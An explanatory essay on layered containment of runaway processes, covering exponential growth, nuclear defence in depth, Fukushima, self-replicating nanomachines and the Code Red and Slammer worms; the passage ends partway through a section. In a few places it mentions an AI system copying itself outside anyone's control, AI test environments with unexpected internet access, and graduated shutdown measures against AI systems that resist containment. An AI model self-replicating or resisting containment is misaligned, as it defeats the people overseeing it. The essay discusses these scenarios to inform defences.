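# Graduated and emergency responses to a runaway process: how layered containment works and when it does harm

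## What a runaway process is, and three ways to contain it

A runaway process is one whose output increases its own rate of growth, so it speeds up until something stops it or it runs out of fuel. Nuclear chain reactions, epidemics, computer worms and market sell-offs are examples, and an AI system that copied itself from machine to machine outside anyone's control would be another. People contain such processes in three ways: they build in limits beforehand, adjust their response as the process grows or shrinks, or take emergency measures that halt or isolate it but cause serious disruption.

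The feedback differs from case to case. In a chain reaction, each uranium nucleus that splits releases neutrons, which can split more nuclei. In an epidemic, each infected person can infect several more. A computer worm is a program that uses every machine it infects to find and infect others. In a market sell-off, falling prices frighten some holders into selling and force others who bought with borrowed money to sell, which pushes prices down further.

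### Growth and doubling time

The simplest model of all four has one equation. Let N be the size of the process, for instance the number of infected people, and suppose that each unit adds to the total at a constant rate r. Growth is then proportional to size:

dN/dt = rN

The solution is N(t) = N₀e^(rt), where N₀ is the size at the start. The doubling time T is the moment when N reaches 2N₀, so e^(rT) = 2, and taking natural logarithms gives

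T = ln 2 / r ≈ 0.693 / r

If r is 0.1 per day, the process doubles about every seven days. Ten doublings multiply its size by 1,024, and twenty by more than a million. Exponential growth can be slow, and early on it often looks insignificant. But half of the process's current size was added in the last doubling time, so a countermeasure that takes effect one doubling time late faces a process twice as large.

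The rate r is the difference between gains and losses. Ma (2020), in *Estimating epidemic exponential growth rate and basic reproduction number*, writes the early growth in the number of infectious people, I, as dI/dt ≈ (β − γ)I, where β is the rate at which each of them infects others and γ is the rate at which they recover. The epidemic grows if β exceeds γ and dies out if β is below γ. Containment can therefore lower β, as isolating patients does, or raise γ. Control rods in a reactor shift a similar balance by absorbing neutrons that would otherwise have split more nuclei.

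A process's doubling time also depends on how long each generation lasts. If every case produces R₀ new cases after a fixed interval G, then R₀ = e^(rG), a relation that *Scenario-driven shifts in future Usutu and West Nile virus outbreak characteristics* uses for mosquito-borne disease. When R₀ is 2, the doubling time is G, so a disease with three days between generations doubles every three days, while a worm that needs three seconds to find its next victims doubles every three seconds.

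Estimates of r from real outbreaks are imprecise. For the 2009 influenza pandemic, *The role of different social contexts in shaping influenza transmission* put the doubling time of daily new infections at 5.4 and 5.6 days in two models that included transmission in schools, and at 7.6 days in one that did not. The 95% interval around the shorter estimates ran from 3.6 to 8.7 days. Ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold rise, would take about five weeks at the low end of that interval and about twelve at the high end.

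No process keeps this up. The usual correction adds a ceiling K, such as the number of people who can catch the disease:

dN/dt = (r/K) × N × (K − N)

While N is small, K − N is almost equal to K and the equation reduces to the exponential one. As N approaches K, growth falls towards zero and the curve forms a flattened S. *Estimating the daily trend in the size of the COVID-19 infected population* fitted this equation to the outbreak in Wuhan. The paper used K for the susceptible population but attributed the slowdown to containment measures. Running out of susceptible people and containment bend the curve in the same way, so nobody can tell from its shape alone whether a process slowed because it neared its natural limit or because somebody contained it.

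A runaway process left to burn out does a lot of harm before it ends. Ma simulated an epidemic in a population of 10,000 that began with ten infected people and doubled about every nine days. Ten doublings would have meant 10,240 people infected at once, more than the whole population, so growth had to slow, and new cases peaked in week 13. Each early case infected 1.5 others on average, so new cases start to fall only after a third of the population has caught the disease.

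In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) sort global catastrophes by how they reach their full size. An asteroid strike is enormous from the first moment. A nuclear war can reach global scale in one or two steps, because a few people control the weapons. A cascading risk, such as an epidemic, grows through many moderate steps. Runaway processes belong to this last group. They expect cascading risks to leave more openings for a response, and containment depends on those openings.

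### Three kinds of containment

A structural constraint is a limit that designers build in before anything goes wrong and that works without anyone having to detect a problem or decide how to respond. According to *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (1991), published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a safety device that has to change from its normal state to a safe one needs a signal to start the change, some force to carry it out, and a means of continuing to operate in the new state. A fixed barrier, such as the metal cladding around nuclear fuel that holds in radioactive material, needs no signal or power.

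Cladding can still crack, whereas the strongest structural constraint removes the hazard altogether. The IAEA calls this an inherent safety characteristic. For example, a plant with no combustible material cannot catch fire. Outside the nuclear industry, structural constraints include a computer network with no internet connection, a cap on how much investors may borrow, and vaccination before an outbreak.

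The strength of a graduated response rises and falls with the measured state of the process. A reactor's control system reduces power slightly when the temperature drifts upwards. A health department may ask people to work from home when cases climb, close large venues if they keep climbing, and relax both rules as cases fall. Graduated responses depend on recent and roughly accurate measurements.

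An emergency response is a drastic, usually all-or-nothing action that halts or isolates the process despite serious disruption or loss. For example, stock exchanges suspend trading, and companies attacked by a computer worm disconnect whole networks. Engineers call the response a trip when it starts automatically because a measurement has crossed a set limit. In a nuclear reactor, they call it a scram, which shuts down the chain reaction within seconds.

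| | Structural constraint | Graduated response | Emergency response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the decision falls | At the design stage | Repeatedly, during the event | In advance for an automatic trip, during the event for a manual one |
| What someone or something must detect | Nothing | The size and direction of the process, continuously | That the process has crossed a limit |
| Speed | Already in place | As fast as measurement and adjustment allow | Very fast if automatic, slow if people must first agree |
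| Cost | Steady, whether or not anything goes wrong | Rises and falls with the strength of the action | Small while on standby, high in use |
| Reversibility | Low: a change means rebuilding | High: operators can ease it in steps | Mixed: a reactor can restart, but some losses are permanent |

These are tendencies, and the second and third columns differ by degree. Closing one school for a week is a graduated response, while closing every school, shop and border on the same day is an emergency response, though both may rest on the same legal powers. Designers choose the limit for an automatic trip long before the event, as they do for a structural constraint, but the trip also needs a working sensor and a working mechanism on the day.

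### The five levels of INSAG-10

Nuclear plants use all three kinds together, under a principle engineers call defence in depth, in which the next layer of protection takes over if one fails. The standard account is the IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), usually called INSAG-10. It was written by the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel of experts that advises the agency's director general.

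Early versions of the principle had three levels. Conservative design left wide margins between operating conditions and the point of failure; control systems corrected abnormal operation; and engineered safety features dealt with accidents. That is close to the division into structural constraints, graduated responses and emergency responses. Then came the core melt at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the explosion at Chernobyl in 1986. The industry added procedures for accidents worse than the designers had planned for, and plans to protect people living outside the plant, so the scheme grew at its emergency end. INSAG-10 sets out five levels:

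| Level | Objective | Main means | Mainly which kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Conservative design, high quality in construction and operation | Structural |
| 2 | Control abnormal operation and detect failures | Control, limiting and protection systems, surveillance | Graduated |
| 3 | Control accidents that the design allowed for | Engineered safety features, accident procedures | Emergency |
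| 4 | Control severe accidents and limit their consequences | Complementary measures, accident management | Emergency |
| 5 | Reduce the harm from a large radioactive release | Off-site emergency response | Emergency |

The last column is approximate because INSAG sorted safeguards by how far an accident has progressed, while the three kinds of containment differ in how a safeguard works. No level corresponds to just one kind. The containment building is the clearest example. It is a pressure-resistant structure with strict limits on leakage, and it is a structural constraint because it is in place from the plant's first day and needs no signal to act as a barrier. But it is most useful in an accident, and INSAG-10 makes protecting it the most important objective for limiting the consequences at Level 4, with cooling and other functions to keep it intact.

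Level 1 has the opposite problem, because it includes not only margins and materials but also staff training, operating instructions and preventive maintenance, which all depend on people's regular work. Level 2 includes the plant's thermal inertia, which works without any detection because a large mass of water and metal heats up slowly. Protection systems appear at both Level 2 and Level 3. Even Level 5 is partly graduated, because the authorities can choose among monitoring, advice to stay indoors, food restrictions and full evacuation.

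Nuclear experts still disagree about the boundary between Levels 3 and 4. The IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) keeps the five levels but gives two ways of dividing them. Accidents that go beyond what the basic design allowed for without melting the core belong to Level 3 in one approach and Level 4 in the other. This difference doesn't affect the comparison with the three kinds of containment, since both levels consist mainly of emergency responses.

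### The claim and its limits

The claim at issue is that no single kind of containment is enough against a runaway process, and that the last kind, the emergency response, can itself be dangerous.

INSAG-10 supports the first part but ranks the levels. It puts prevention first because a plant behaves less predictably once it has left normal conditions, so measures that keep it in those conditions generally work better than measures that limit the damage afterwards. INSAG still held that dismissing off-site emergency plans would contradict the principle, however unlikely the plans are to be used.

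That position is somewhat harder to defend for small modular reactors, which contain less radioactive material than large plants and rely more on passive features, such as cooling that needs no outside power. For some designs, the claimed frequencies of core damage and of large early releases are about a tenth of the earlier targets, which were roughly one in 100,000 and one in a million per year. In the IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024), INSAG responded that all five levels remain the starting point and that designers should not assume they can leave one out. It accepted that Level 4, as now defined, might not apply to a reactor whose core cannot melt, provided that a thorough analysis showed this. A structural constraint may therefore be enough where designers can remove a hazard, and the general claim concerns processes for which they cannot.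 INSAG's position also rests more on expert judgement than on measurement, because operating experience can hardly confirm frequencies this low.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with an economic argument. They distinguish prevention, response and resilience, which is the ability of some people to survive and rebuild. The first improvements to any layer tend to be the cheapest, so a large enough budget does the most good when planners spread it over all three. But a small budget may run out before the second layer becomes the better value. Planners would also waste money on a layer that can do almost nothing, such as a response to an asteroid that has already hit.

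*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to large networks of AI agents that trade and cooperate, and might together acquire abilities that no single agent has. It argues that no individual measure is likely to be sufficient, and proposes four layers of defence. The first layer consists of market rules and structural constraints meant to prevent runaway dynamics, and the other three are safeguards on each agent, monitoring and regulation. The layers must fail for largely unrelated reasons, a condition that any layered scheme has to meet.

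Even moderate measures can do harm. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that travel restrictions during a pandemic might slow research on a treatment. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) proposes graduated measures against AI systems that actively resist containment. The lower level consists of splitting or shutting down networks, cutting off computing power and coordinating between countries. At the upper level, governments would shut down critical infrastructure, including electricity and production, "accepting catastrophic collateral damage" to avert an existential outcome. Such a shutdown is right only if the AI system would otherwise have done something worse, and whoever orders it has to judge this before anyone can know.

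## Why built-in limits are not enough on their own

Structural constraints need no detection, decision or power during an emergency, so even a process that doubles every few seconds cannot grow too fast for them to work. Other layers are worth paying for only because these constraints are not always strong enough.

### Designing the hazard out

Chemical engineers have developed this idea extensively. Before 1977, according to the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), the industry controlled hazards with better procedures, more safety interlocks and better emergency response. But in 1974 a vapour cloud exploded at a plant in Flixborough, England, killing 28 people and destroying much of the site. Many more would have died on a weekday. Trevor Kletz, of the chemical company ICI, responded in 1977 with a lecture called "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". According to the American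 Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2012), Kletz argued that companies should eliminate hazards where they can, rather than rely on safety systems and procedures to manage them.

In inherently safer design, engineers can keep less of a hazardous material on site, use it in a milder form, replace it with a safer one, or simplify the plant so that fewer things can go wrong. AIChE's *Apply Inherently Safer Design Concepts to Existing Facilities* gives dynamite as an early example. In 1867, Alfred Nobel made nitroglycerine safer to handle by soaking it into an inert material. The Chemical Engineer's *Flixborough 50 Years On* gives feeding vessels by gravity as an example of simplification. A plant that does this needs fewer pumps, so it has fewer sources of leaks.

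Storing less methyl isocyanate could have prevented the 1984 disaster in Bhopal, India, where a leak of the chemical killed thousands of people. The plant made it as an intermediate step in production and stored it for convenience. According to Chemical Processing's *Fast Facts Podcast*, if the plant had used the chemical as fast as it made it, the worst possible leak would have been a few kilograms from a broken pipe, compared with a hundred tons from a tank. An alarm or an evacuation plan probably would not have done as much.

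In the growth equation, a smaller stock means a lower ceiling K: the process runs out of fuel while it is still small. Other structural constraints act on the growth rate r. Most power reactors, for example, have negative temperature feedback. When the chain reaction speeds up, the fuel gets hotter, and hot uranium-238 captures more neutrons without splitting. In a water-cooled reactor the water also expands, which makes it worse at slowing neutrons to the speeds at which they split uranium most easily. Both effects leave fewer neutrons to continue the reaction. In simplified form,

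r = r₀ − a(T − T₀)

where r₀ is the growth rate that a disturbance, such as the withdrawal of a control rod, would cause at the normal temperature T₀, T is the actual temperature, and a is the strength of the feedback. Growth stops when r reaches zero, at T = T₀ + r₀/a.

The formula also shows the limits of this protection. The reactor settles at a higher temperature, not at zero power, and a larger disturbance raises that temperature further. If r₀/a is large enough, the fuel will fail before growth stops. The feedback also works in reverse, so a sudden inflow of cold water speeds the reaction up. It has no effect on decay heat, which the reaction's radioactive products keep releasing after the reaction ends.

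Inherently safer design has similar limits. Many chemical processes need hazardous materials, sometimes in large quantities. The Chemical Engineer notes that moderation makes a hazard rarer or less severe but does not remove it. Some improvements also introduce a new hazard that is harder to see. Stainless alloys may corrode more slowly than carbon steel, but chlorides can cause cracks that inspectors struggle to detect before the part breaks. Chemical Processing's *Use Elegant Design to Bolster Inherent Safety* therefore suggests that carbon steel may be the inherently safer choice if the plant has a strong inspection and replacement programme.

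### Why barriers need protection

The IAEA's INSAG-10 gives the general argument against relying on built-in limits alone in its fourth paragraph. Early reactor designers placed several barriers between radioactive material and the environment. In a water-cooled reactor, these are the fuel material, its metal cladding, the vessel and pipes of the cooling system, and the containment. INSAG held that such barriers by themselves "cannot provide the necessary assurance of safety", because the scheme includes nothing to protect them. The five levels of defence provide that protection, and the IAEA's guide to assessing plants describes them as complementary.

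INSAG gave only this brief reason, but the rest of its report and the history of accidents show several ways in which barriers fail.

Designers have to size a barrier for an assumed worst case. In a nuclear plant, they choose a set of hypothetical accidents, each standing for a group of similar events, and show that the safety systems can cope with them. INSAG-10 concedes that there can be no guarantee against something worse. If engineers build a wall against a flood so large that the chance of a bigger one is 1 in 1,000 each year, the chance of at least one bigger flood over 40 years of operation is 1 − 0.999⁴⁰, or about 4%. That assumes they estimated the odds correctly, which is difficult when reliable records cover much less than a thousand years. Protection also tends to end abruptly, because a flood only slightly higher than the wall can fill a basement.

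The process can also damage the barrier that contains it. Heat can breach a reactor's four barriers one after another. Overheated cladding reacts with steam, which produces hydrogen and more heat. The fuel melts and damages the vessel, while steam and hydrogen raise the pressure in the containment. Each failure puts more load on the next barrier, so multiplying four small failure probabilities as if they were independent would greatly understate the risk.

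Any useful system must also have openings. Steam has to leave a reactor and water has to return, and cables and workers need a way in. INSAG-10 lists control of these penetrations among the functions that protect the containment, and calls for special care when operators open a barrier, for instance during a shutdown. An opening needs a door or a valve, and most valves need a signal and power to move, so the barrier then depends on things that a structural constraint was supposed to do without. People may also not know that an opening exists, as when AI test environments turned out to have a live internet connection.

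Finally, a fixed barrier blocks only the routes its designers thought of. The IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* reports that after a 2007 earthquake at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, another Japanese nuclear plant, water from a broken underground pipe in the fire-extinguishing system flooded the Unit 1 reactor building. A sea wall would not have prevented this. People can respond to such surprises if they have enough time and information, and INSAG-10 gives this as one reason to value trained staff despite their errors.

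### The flooding of Fukushima Daiichi

All of these weaknesses contributed to the accident at Fukushima Daiichi, a plant on Japan's Pacific coast that belonged to the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The IAEA traced how estimates of the largest likely tsunami changed over the plant's life:

| Estimate or event | Basis | Height |
|---|---|---|
| Original design | The tsunami from Chile's 1960 earthquake, as observed at a port in Fukushima Prefecture | 3.1 m |
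| Sea walls | Maximum tsunami they were designed for | 5.5 m |
| TEPCO's 2009 estimate | Newer data on the seabed and tides | 6.1 m |
| TEPCO's trial calculation, 2007–2009 | A magnitude 8.3 earthquake off the Fukushima coast | About 15 m |
| 11 March 2011 | The largest wave | 14–15 m |

The low estimates relied on historical records, which contained no large earthquake in the part of the Japan Trench opposite the plant. Engineers took this as evidence that none would occur, although earthquakes of about magnitude 9 had struck similar plate boundaries in Chile and Alaska in the 1960s. After the 6.1 m estimate, TEPCO raised the motors of some pumps. After the 15 m calculation, it asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to review the method, which it was still doing in March 2011. TEPCO took no interim measures, and the regulator did not demand any.

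The site's original height of about 35 m above sea level gave it better protection, but the builders lowered the ground to make room for the reactors. TEPCO's *The Development of and Lessons from the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident* (2013) gives the ground level as 10 m at Units 1–4 and 13 m at Units 5 and 6. AIChE uses a very similar choice to explain inherently safer design, saying that a village on high ground is inherently safer than one that relies on dikes.

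The earthquake struck at 14:46. Sensors detected the shaking and shut down the three reactors that were running, which ended the chain reaction. The runaway process in the strict sense was therefore under control from the start, and the rest of the accident came from decay heat. Even five hours after a shutdown, TEPCO calculates, a large reactor produces enough of it to boil away a ton of water every few minutes. Removing that heat took electricity, and the plant lost its supplies in this order:

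1. **Off-site power.** The earthquake damaged power lines and substations. The emergency diesel generators started automatically.
2. **Seawater pumps.** The first wave arrived about 40 minutes after the earthquake, and the sea walls held it back. About ten minutes later the largest wave overwhelmed them and wrecked the pumps on the shore, which cooled most of the diesel generators.
3. **Alternating current.** Water entered the buildings through an air intake for the diesel generators, an entrance to the turbine building and an equipment hatch. It flooded generators and the switchgear that distributed their power. Units 1–5 lost all alternating current.
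4. **Direct current.** Over the next 10 to 15 minutes, flooding disabled the batteries or their connections in Units 1, 2 and 4. The operators of Units 1 and 2 could no longer read the pressure or the water level in their reactors.

Unit 1 had a cooling system that was close to a structural constraint. Steam flowed from the reactor into tubes submerged in a tank of cold water, condensed there and ran back by gravity. The system needed no pump, but its pipes had valves. Operators had closed some of the valves outside the containment just before the tsunami, as their procedures required, because the reactor was cooling too fast. Other valves, inside the containment, were designed to close and seal it if their control power failed, but closing them also cut off the cooling that every barrier depended on. When the operators reopened the outer valves that evening, cooling did not resume, which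 indicated that the inner ones had shut.

The heat then damaged the containment. The first pressure reading from Unit 1, at 23:50, was above the maximum the designers had considered. Early the next morning the pressure fell although nobody had opened a vent, so gas was escaping by an unknown path. Fuel melted in Units 1, 2 and 3, all three containment vessels failed, hydrogen exploded in three reactor buildings, and the authorities evacuated everyone within 20 km.

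Flooding from the tsunami is a better explanation for the loss of emergency power than the earthquake, though some experts have argued that the earthquake caused it. TEPCO acknowledged this disagreement in 2017 but reported that most experts blamed the tsunami. Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority examined one of Unit 1's two emergency power systems and concluded that water had probably short-circuited its switchgear. That system failed between 15:35:59 and 15:36:59, which fits the arrival of the wave.

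The other plants on the coast give some support to the argument that a higher sea wall would have been enough at Fukushima Daiichi. According to figures from the American Nuclear Society, the tsunami exceeded the design height at three of four plants. The exception was Onagawa, where the wave reached 13 m, the design allowed for 13.6 m, and the ground at the main buildings was 13.8 m high. The built-in limit worked there with less than a metre to spare. But it is much easier to identify a good assumption after the event. At Fukushima Daiichi, an almost exact prediction existed beforehand, and the wall stayed as it was while experts discussed the prediction.

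Units 5 and 6 offer more direct evidence for having backups behind the wall. Water flooded that part of the site too, but one air-cooled generator at Unit 6 kept running. Operators used it to cool Unit 6 and connected it to Unit 5 about 16.5 hours after the blackout began. Both reactors reached a stable cold state on 20 March without melting. Neither had been operating when the earthquake struck, so they produced less heat than Units 1–3, but they still needed cooling. At Units 1–4, the water that got past the wall also disabled the backups, a common-cause failure.

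### Machines that copy themselves

A long-running dispute about nanotechnology, the engineering of machines at the scale of molecules, concerns a process that would grow by consuming what it reaches. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler warned that artificial "bacteria" able to build copies of themselves out of living matter could spread like pollen and destroy the biosphere within days. The scenario became known as grey goo. Nobody has built such a machine, so both sides argue from physics and engineering principles.

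Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, calculated how fast such machines could spread. He started with unrestricted growth. The simplest one would need about 70 million atoms, weigh 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg and take about 100 seconds to copy itself. All life on Earth contains enough carbon for roughly 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg of these machines. With a growth rate of 1/100 per second, a single machine would reach that mass after

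t = 100 × ln(1.2 × 10¹⁵ / 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 7,600 seconds

or just over two hours.

Waste heat would stop self-replicating machines from growing exponentially long before their mass matched that of all living things. Freitas assumed that building each kilogram of machine would release about 100 megajoules. The Earth can radiate more heat only by getting hotter, so any maximum temperature implies a maximum rate of construction. If the machines had to keep the average surface temperature at or below 27 °C, they would reach that rate when their total mass was only 0.001% of the mass of living things. They would then grow at a constant rate, so each doubling would take twice as long as the one before, and the last 17 would take about seven months. Machines that warmed the planet by only about 4 °C, which Freitas considered close to the threshold for immediate detection, would take about 20 months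 to reach the same mass.

This heat limit is a structural constraint that nobody had to build. It slows the machines without stopping them, and the extra months help only if somebody notices the warming and can act. Freitas reached the same conclusion and called for continuous infrared monitoring by satellite, a long-term research programme on defences, and an immediate international moratorium on building artificial replicators that can forage for themselves.

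Freitas's figures depend heavily on his assumption of 100 megajoules per kilogram. Drexler had suggested that almost perfectly efficient chemistry might release only 0.1 megajoules per kilogram. In that case, Freitas found, the final doubling could take about 1,000 seconds without boiling the water the machines needed. He knew of no design that could achieve this. Living things, after a very long evolution, use about 38 megajoules per kilogram of carbon they fix. His assumption therefore seems reasonable for early machines, though not for every possible one.

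Chris Phoenix and Drexler took Kletz's approach in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004). They argued that molecular manufacturing does not need self-contained replicators. A small factory can make the parts for another factory while fixed in place, running on supplied chemicals and following instructions from outside. It could not live off natural materials or evolve. Drexler still accepted that physics permits runaway replicators, but said that the tools of the time could not produce one and that nobody's development plans required one.

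Their argument is the better one for accidents. A factory that cannot use anything in the natural environment cannot spread through it, however badly its software fails, and this holds whether or not Freitas was right about waste heat. Freitas also considered an accidental origin very unlikely, because a machine able to digest every kind of living matter would take long and deliberate work to design. An accident would also probably begin in one place, and Freitas estimated that machines drifting on the wind from a single site would need about a month to cover the globe.

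Safe designs do not prevent deliberate misuse, because they protect only when people choose to use them. Phoenix and Drexler wanted governments to prohibit anything resembling a dangerous replicator, and a prohibition requires inspectors and a response to violations. They also thought that other weapons made with nanotechnology would be easier to build than replicators and more attractive to armies.

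Freitas's heat limit applies to attackers as well, but they could work around much of it. Releasing machines at a million sites would cut the spreading time from a month to about 40 minutes. Attackers could also let the machines multiply quietly to a certain number, then have them stop copying and destroy living things directly, which would avoid the heat produced by turning all that matter into machines. Freitas thought defenders would have several advantages while the machines were still multiplying, including that destroying a complex machine takes fewer resources than building it. Once the destruction began, only defenses prepared in advance would remain fully effective. To catch the machines earlier, defenders would need some 10²¹ microscopic monitors to check every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year.

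Critics objected to both the conclusion and the remedy. *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, a mailing-list reply from May 2000, argued that even a flawless calculation would not establish a safe path to nanotechnology, because the first military uses would be better aircraft and mass-produced nuclear weapons, and an arms race would produce cleverer replicators than those Freitas had analysed. The computer scientist Bill Joy objected to the idea of a protective "nanoshield" against the machines. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) replied that effective countermeasures should be feasible with significant effort, and that trying to block the research would fail and would slow responsible developers the most. Their reply gives a reason to work on defences, but it does not show that the defences would be ready in time.

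Defenders would have the least time against airborne machines that ran on sunlight and took their carbon from the air. Freitas estimated that these could copy themselves about every 2,750 seconds. Existing instruments would detect them when they blocked about 1% of the sunlight, and a complete blackout would follow 2,750 × ln 100 seconds later, or about three and a half hours. The machines would then have cut off their own energy supply and could no longer multiply exponentially, so Freitas expected the defenders to catch up. But his proposed defensive fleet, already built and waiting at a million sites, would need about 24 hours to sweep the atmosphere once.

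## How delay decides which responses can still work

A response can be strong enough to stop a process and still come too late to prevent the harm, as with Freitas's defensive fleet. The growth equation gives the latest time at which a response can still prevent that harm.

### The time available

Suppose a response works only while the process is no larger than C. Hospitals can isolate only so many patients, for instance, and a repair team can clean only so many computers. A process that starts at size N₀ and doubles every T has the size N₀ × 2^(t/T) after time t, so it reaches C at

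t = T × log₂(C/N₀)

The response delay has to be shorter than this. If people need a time A to decide and act once they have noticed the process, the time they have for noticing it is

T × log₂(C/N₀) − A

Suppose a response takes ten days to decide on and carry out, and can handle a process up to 100 times its starting size. The process reaches that size after about 6.64 doublings. If it doubles every three days, that takes 19.9 days, which leaves about ten days to notice it. If it doubles daily, that takes 6.6 days, so even people who noticed at once would act more than three days too late.

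Extra capacity adds little time, because the deadline depends on the logarithm of C. A response with ten times the capacity gains only 3.3 doubling times. Against daily doubling, that moves the deadline to 9.97 days, just short of the ten days needed. Slowing the process from the start so that it doubles every two days moves the deadline further, to 13.3 days. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore think it is worth slowing a process that nobody can yet stop, provided that some other measure can eventually stop it.

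The same formula gives the size at which an alarm has to sound, C × 2^(−A/T). If the response needs ten days and the process doubles every three days, the alarm has to sound at a tenth of the size the response can handle. If the process doubles every day, the alarm has to sound at about a thousandth of that size, which is well below the size at which the process in this example began.

Planners rarely know T precisely. Estimates of T for the 2009 influenza pandemic ranged from 3.6 to 8.7 days, which in this example would leave from two to almost seven weeks to notice the problem.

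### Removing faster than the process grows

A timely response can still be too weak. A countermeasure that removes a fraction u of the process per unit of time lowers the growth rate from r to r − u, so the process shrinks only if u is greater than r. If u is half of r, the process still grows, but takes twice as long to double. Since r = ln 2 / T, where T is the original doubling time, u has to exceed 0.23 per day if the process doubles every three days and 0.69 per day if it doubles every day.

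Responders with limited staff cannot remove a constant fraction of a growing process. If they can remove at most m units a day, they keep up only while rN is less than m, so the largest process they can handle is C = m/r. A team that cleans 1,000 computers a day can contain a worm that doubles every three days if it has infected fewer than about 4,300 machines. If the worm doubles daily, the limit is about 1,400. Faster growth lowers C and shortens the time the process takes to reach it.

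### Why reactors can be controlled

Nuclear reactors would grow too fast for any control system if every neutron appeared at the moment of fission. In a CANDU reactor, a Canadian design that uses heavy water, such a "prompt" neutron takes about a thousandth of a second to cause the next fission. But according to CANDU Fundamentals' *Changes In Reactor Power With Time* (2004), 0.65% of the neutrons from uranium-235 come from the decay of fission products, on average about 13 seconds later. The average time per generation is then

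0.9935 × 0.001 s + 0.0065 × 13 s ≈ 0.085 s

Fewer than one neutron in 150 thus makes the average generation 85 times longer.

Engineers describe the reaction by k, the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the previous generation. Power is steady when k is 1. When k is slightly larger, power grows at the rate r = (k − 1)/ℓ, where ℓ is the average generation time. The course slides *Power Changes in a Critical Reactor* (2004) give an example in which k rises from 1 to 1.0005. If all neutrons were prompt, power would increase about 150-fold in ten seconds. With delayed neutrons included in ℓ, it increases by 6% in the same time.

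That average leaves out a small jump at the start. In the slides' calculation that treats prompt and delayed neutrons separately and assumes a delayed share of 0.5%, power rises by about 11% almost at once and then grows slowly, for a total rise of a little over 20% after ten seconds. A control system can still handle this. Delayed neutrons make a bigger difference in reactors where prompt neutrons cause new fissions sooner. In an example from BYU's *Nuclear Reactor Theory IV*, a rise in k of 0.001 multiplies power by 117 in one second without delayed neutrons and by 1.012 with them.

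Delayed neutrons give this protection only up to a point. In a steady reactor, the prompt neutrons alone fall short of sustaining the reaction, and each generation needs the delayed ones to make up the difference. If β is the delayed share, the prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction by themselves once

k × (1 − β) = 1

which happens when k exceeds 1 by approximately β. The reactor is then prompt critical, and above that point power grows at the pace of the prompt neutrons. The US Department of Energy (DOE), in *Stable Period Equation* (1993), points out that the neutrons do not suddenly behave differently at this threshold, because growth speeds up steadily on the way there. A reactor that merely comes close is likely to suffer damage, and one that has passed it could increase its power by several thousand percent in under a second. The margin also depends on the fuel. DOE's *Prompt and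 Delayed Neutrons Summary* (1993) gives a delayed share of only 0.21% for plutonium-239.

*CANDU Fundamentals* notes that even very fast shutdown systems need a second or so to take effect. At Chernobyl, according to *Nuclear Reactors*, the operators pressed the emergency button four seconds before the explosion, but the control rods needed 18 seconds to go all the way in.

Designers therefore have to use structural constraints to keep a reactor away from prompt criticality. The normal control system of a CANDU reactor cannot raise k by more than about 0.0001 per second, even if it fails. At that rate, using up a delayed share of 0.5% would take about 50 seconds, which is ample time for an automatic shutdown. The exception is TRIGA research reactors, which operators deliberately push past prompt criticality to produce short pulses of power. The IAEA attributes this to specially designed fuel,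 which ends the pulse by itself as it heats up, so nobody has to react in time.

CANDU's automatic layers respond to the speed of a power rise as well as its size. Normal regulation keeps the increase below about 0.8% of current power per second, a rate that would double power in nearly a minute and a half. At 8% per second, the regulating system drops absorber rods into the core. One shutdown system acts at 10% per second, when power would double in about seven seconds, and the other at 15%, when it would double in about five.

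### Code Red and Slammer

Two computer worms show what happens when a process grows much faster than people can respond. Code Red spread through a flaw in Microsoft's web server software in July 2001 and infected about 359,000 machines. Slammer attacked Microsoft's database software on 25 January 2003 and infected at least 75,000. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) puts Code Red's doubling time at about 37 minutes and Slammer's at 8.5 seconds, give or take a second, during its first minute.

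These doubling times fit the rest of the record well. Growing from one machine to 359,000 takes 18.5 doublings, or 11.4 hours at Code Red's pace. The real outbreak lasted about 14 hours because growth slowed near the end. Slammer needed about 16 doublings, or 2.3 minutes. It reached its full scanning rate after about three minutes, when its own traffic was already clogging the network, and infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

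Both worms targeted addresses at random. Code Red had to open a connection to each address and wait for a reply, which limited how many it could try. Slammer fitted into a single 404-byte packet and needed no reply, so an infected machine could send packets as fast as its internet connection allowed. Early in the outbreak, each infected machine sent about 4,000 packets a second on average.

Network administrators reacted quickly by human standards, and within an hour many sites were blocking the port that Slammer used, a numbered channel for one kind of traffic. Moore and colleagues found that the blocking relieved the network but did nothing to limit the spread, because almost every vulnerable machine was already infected. The worm carried no destructive code, but its traffic alone caused airlines to cancel flights. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that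 it also knocked out part of Bank of America's cash machine network and the data terminals of an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington.

Microsoft had released a patch in July 2002, six months earlier. The patch was a structural constraint: it made a machine immune however fast the worm spread. But patching after an outbreak has begun is slow. It took 16 days before most of the machines exposed to Code Red were fixed, and thousands were still vulnerable after six weeks.

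### How fast and how widely filters have to act

In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated what an automatic defence would have to achieve against a worm resembling Code Red. The worm could infect 360,000 machines, and each infected machine sent ten random probes per second. They compared blacklisting, which blocks all traffic from machines known to be infected, with content filtering, which blocks any packet that contains the worm's code. They counted a defence as completely effective if it kept infections to 1% of vulnerable machines after 24 hours in 95% of outbreaks.

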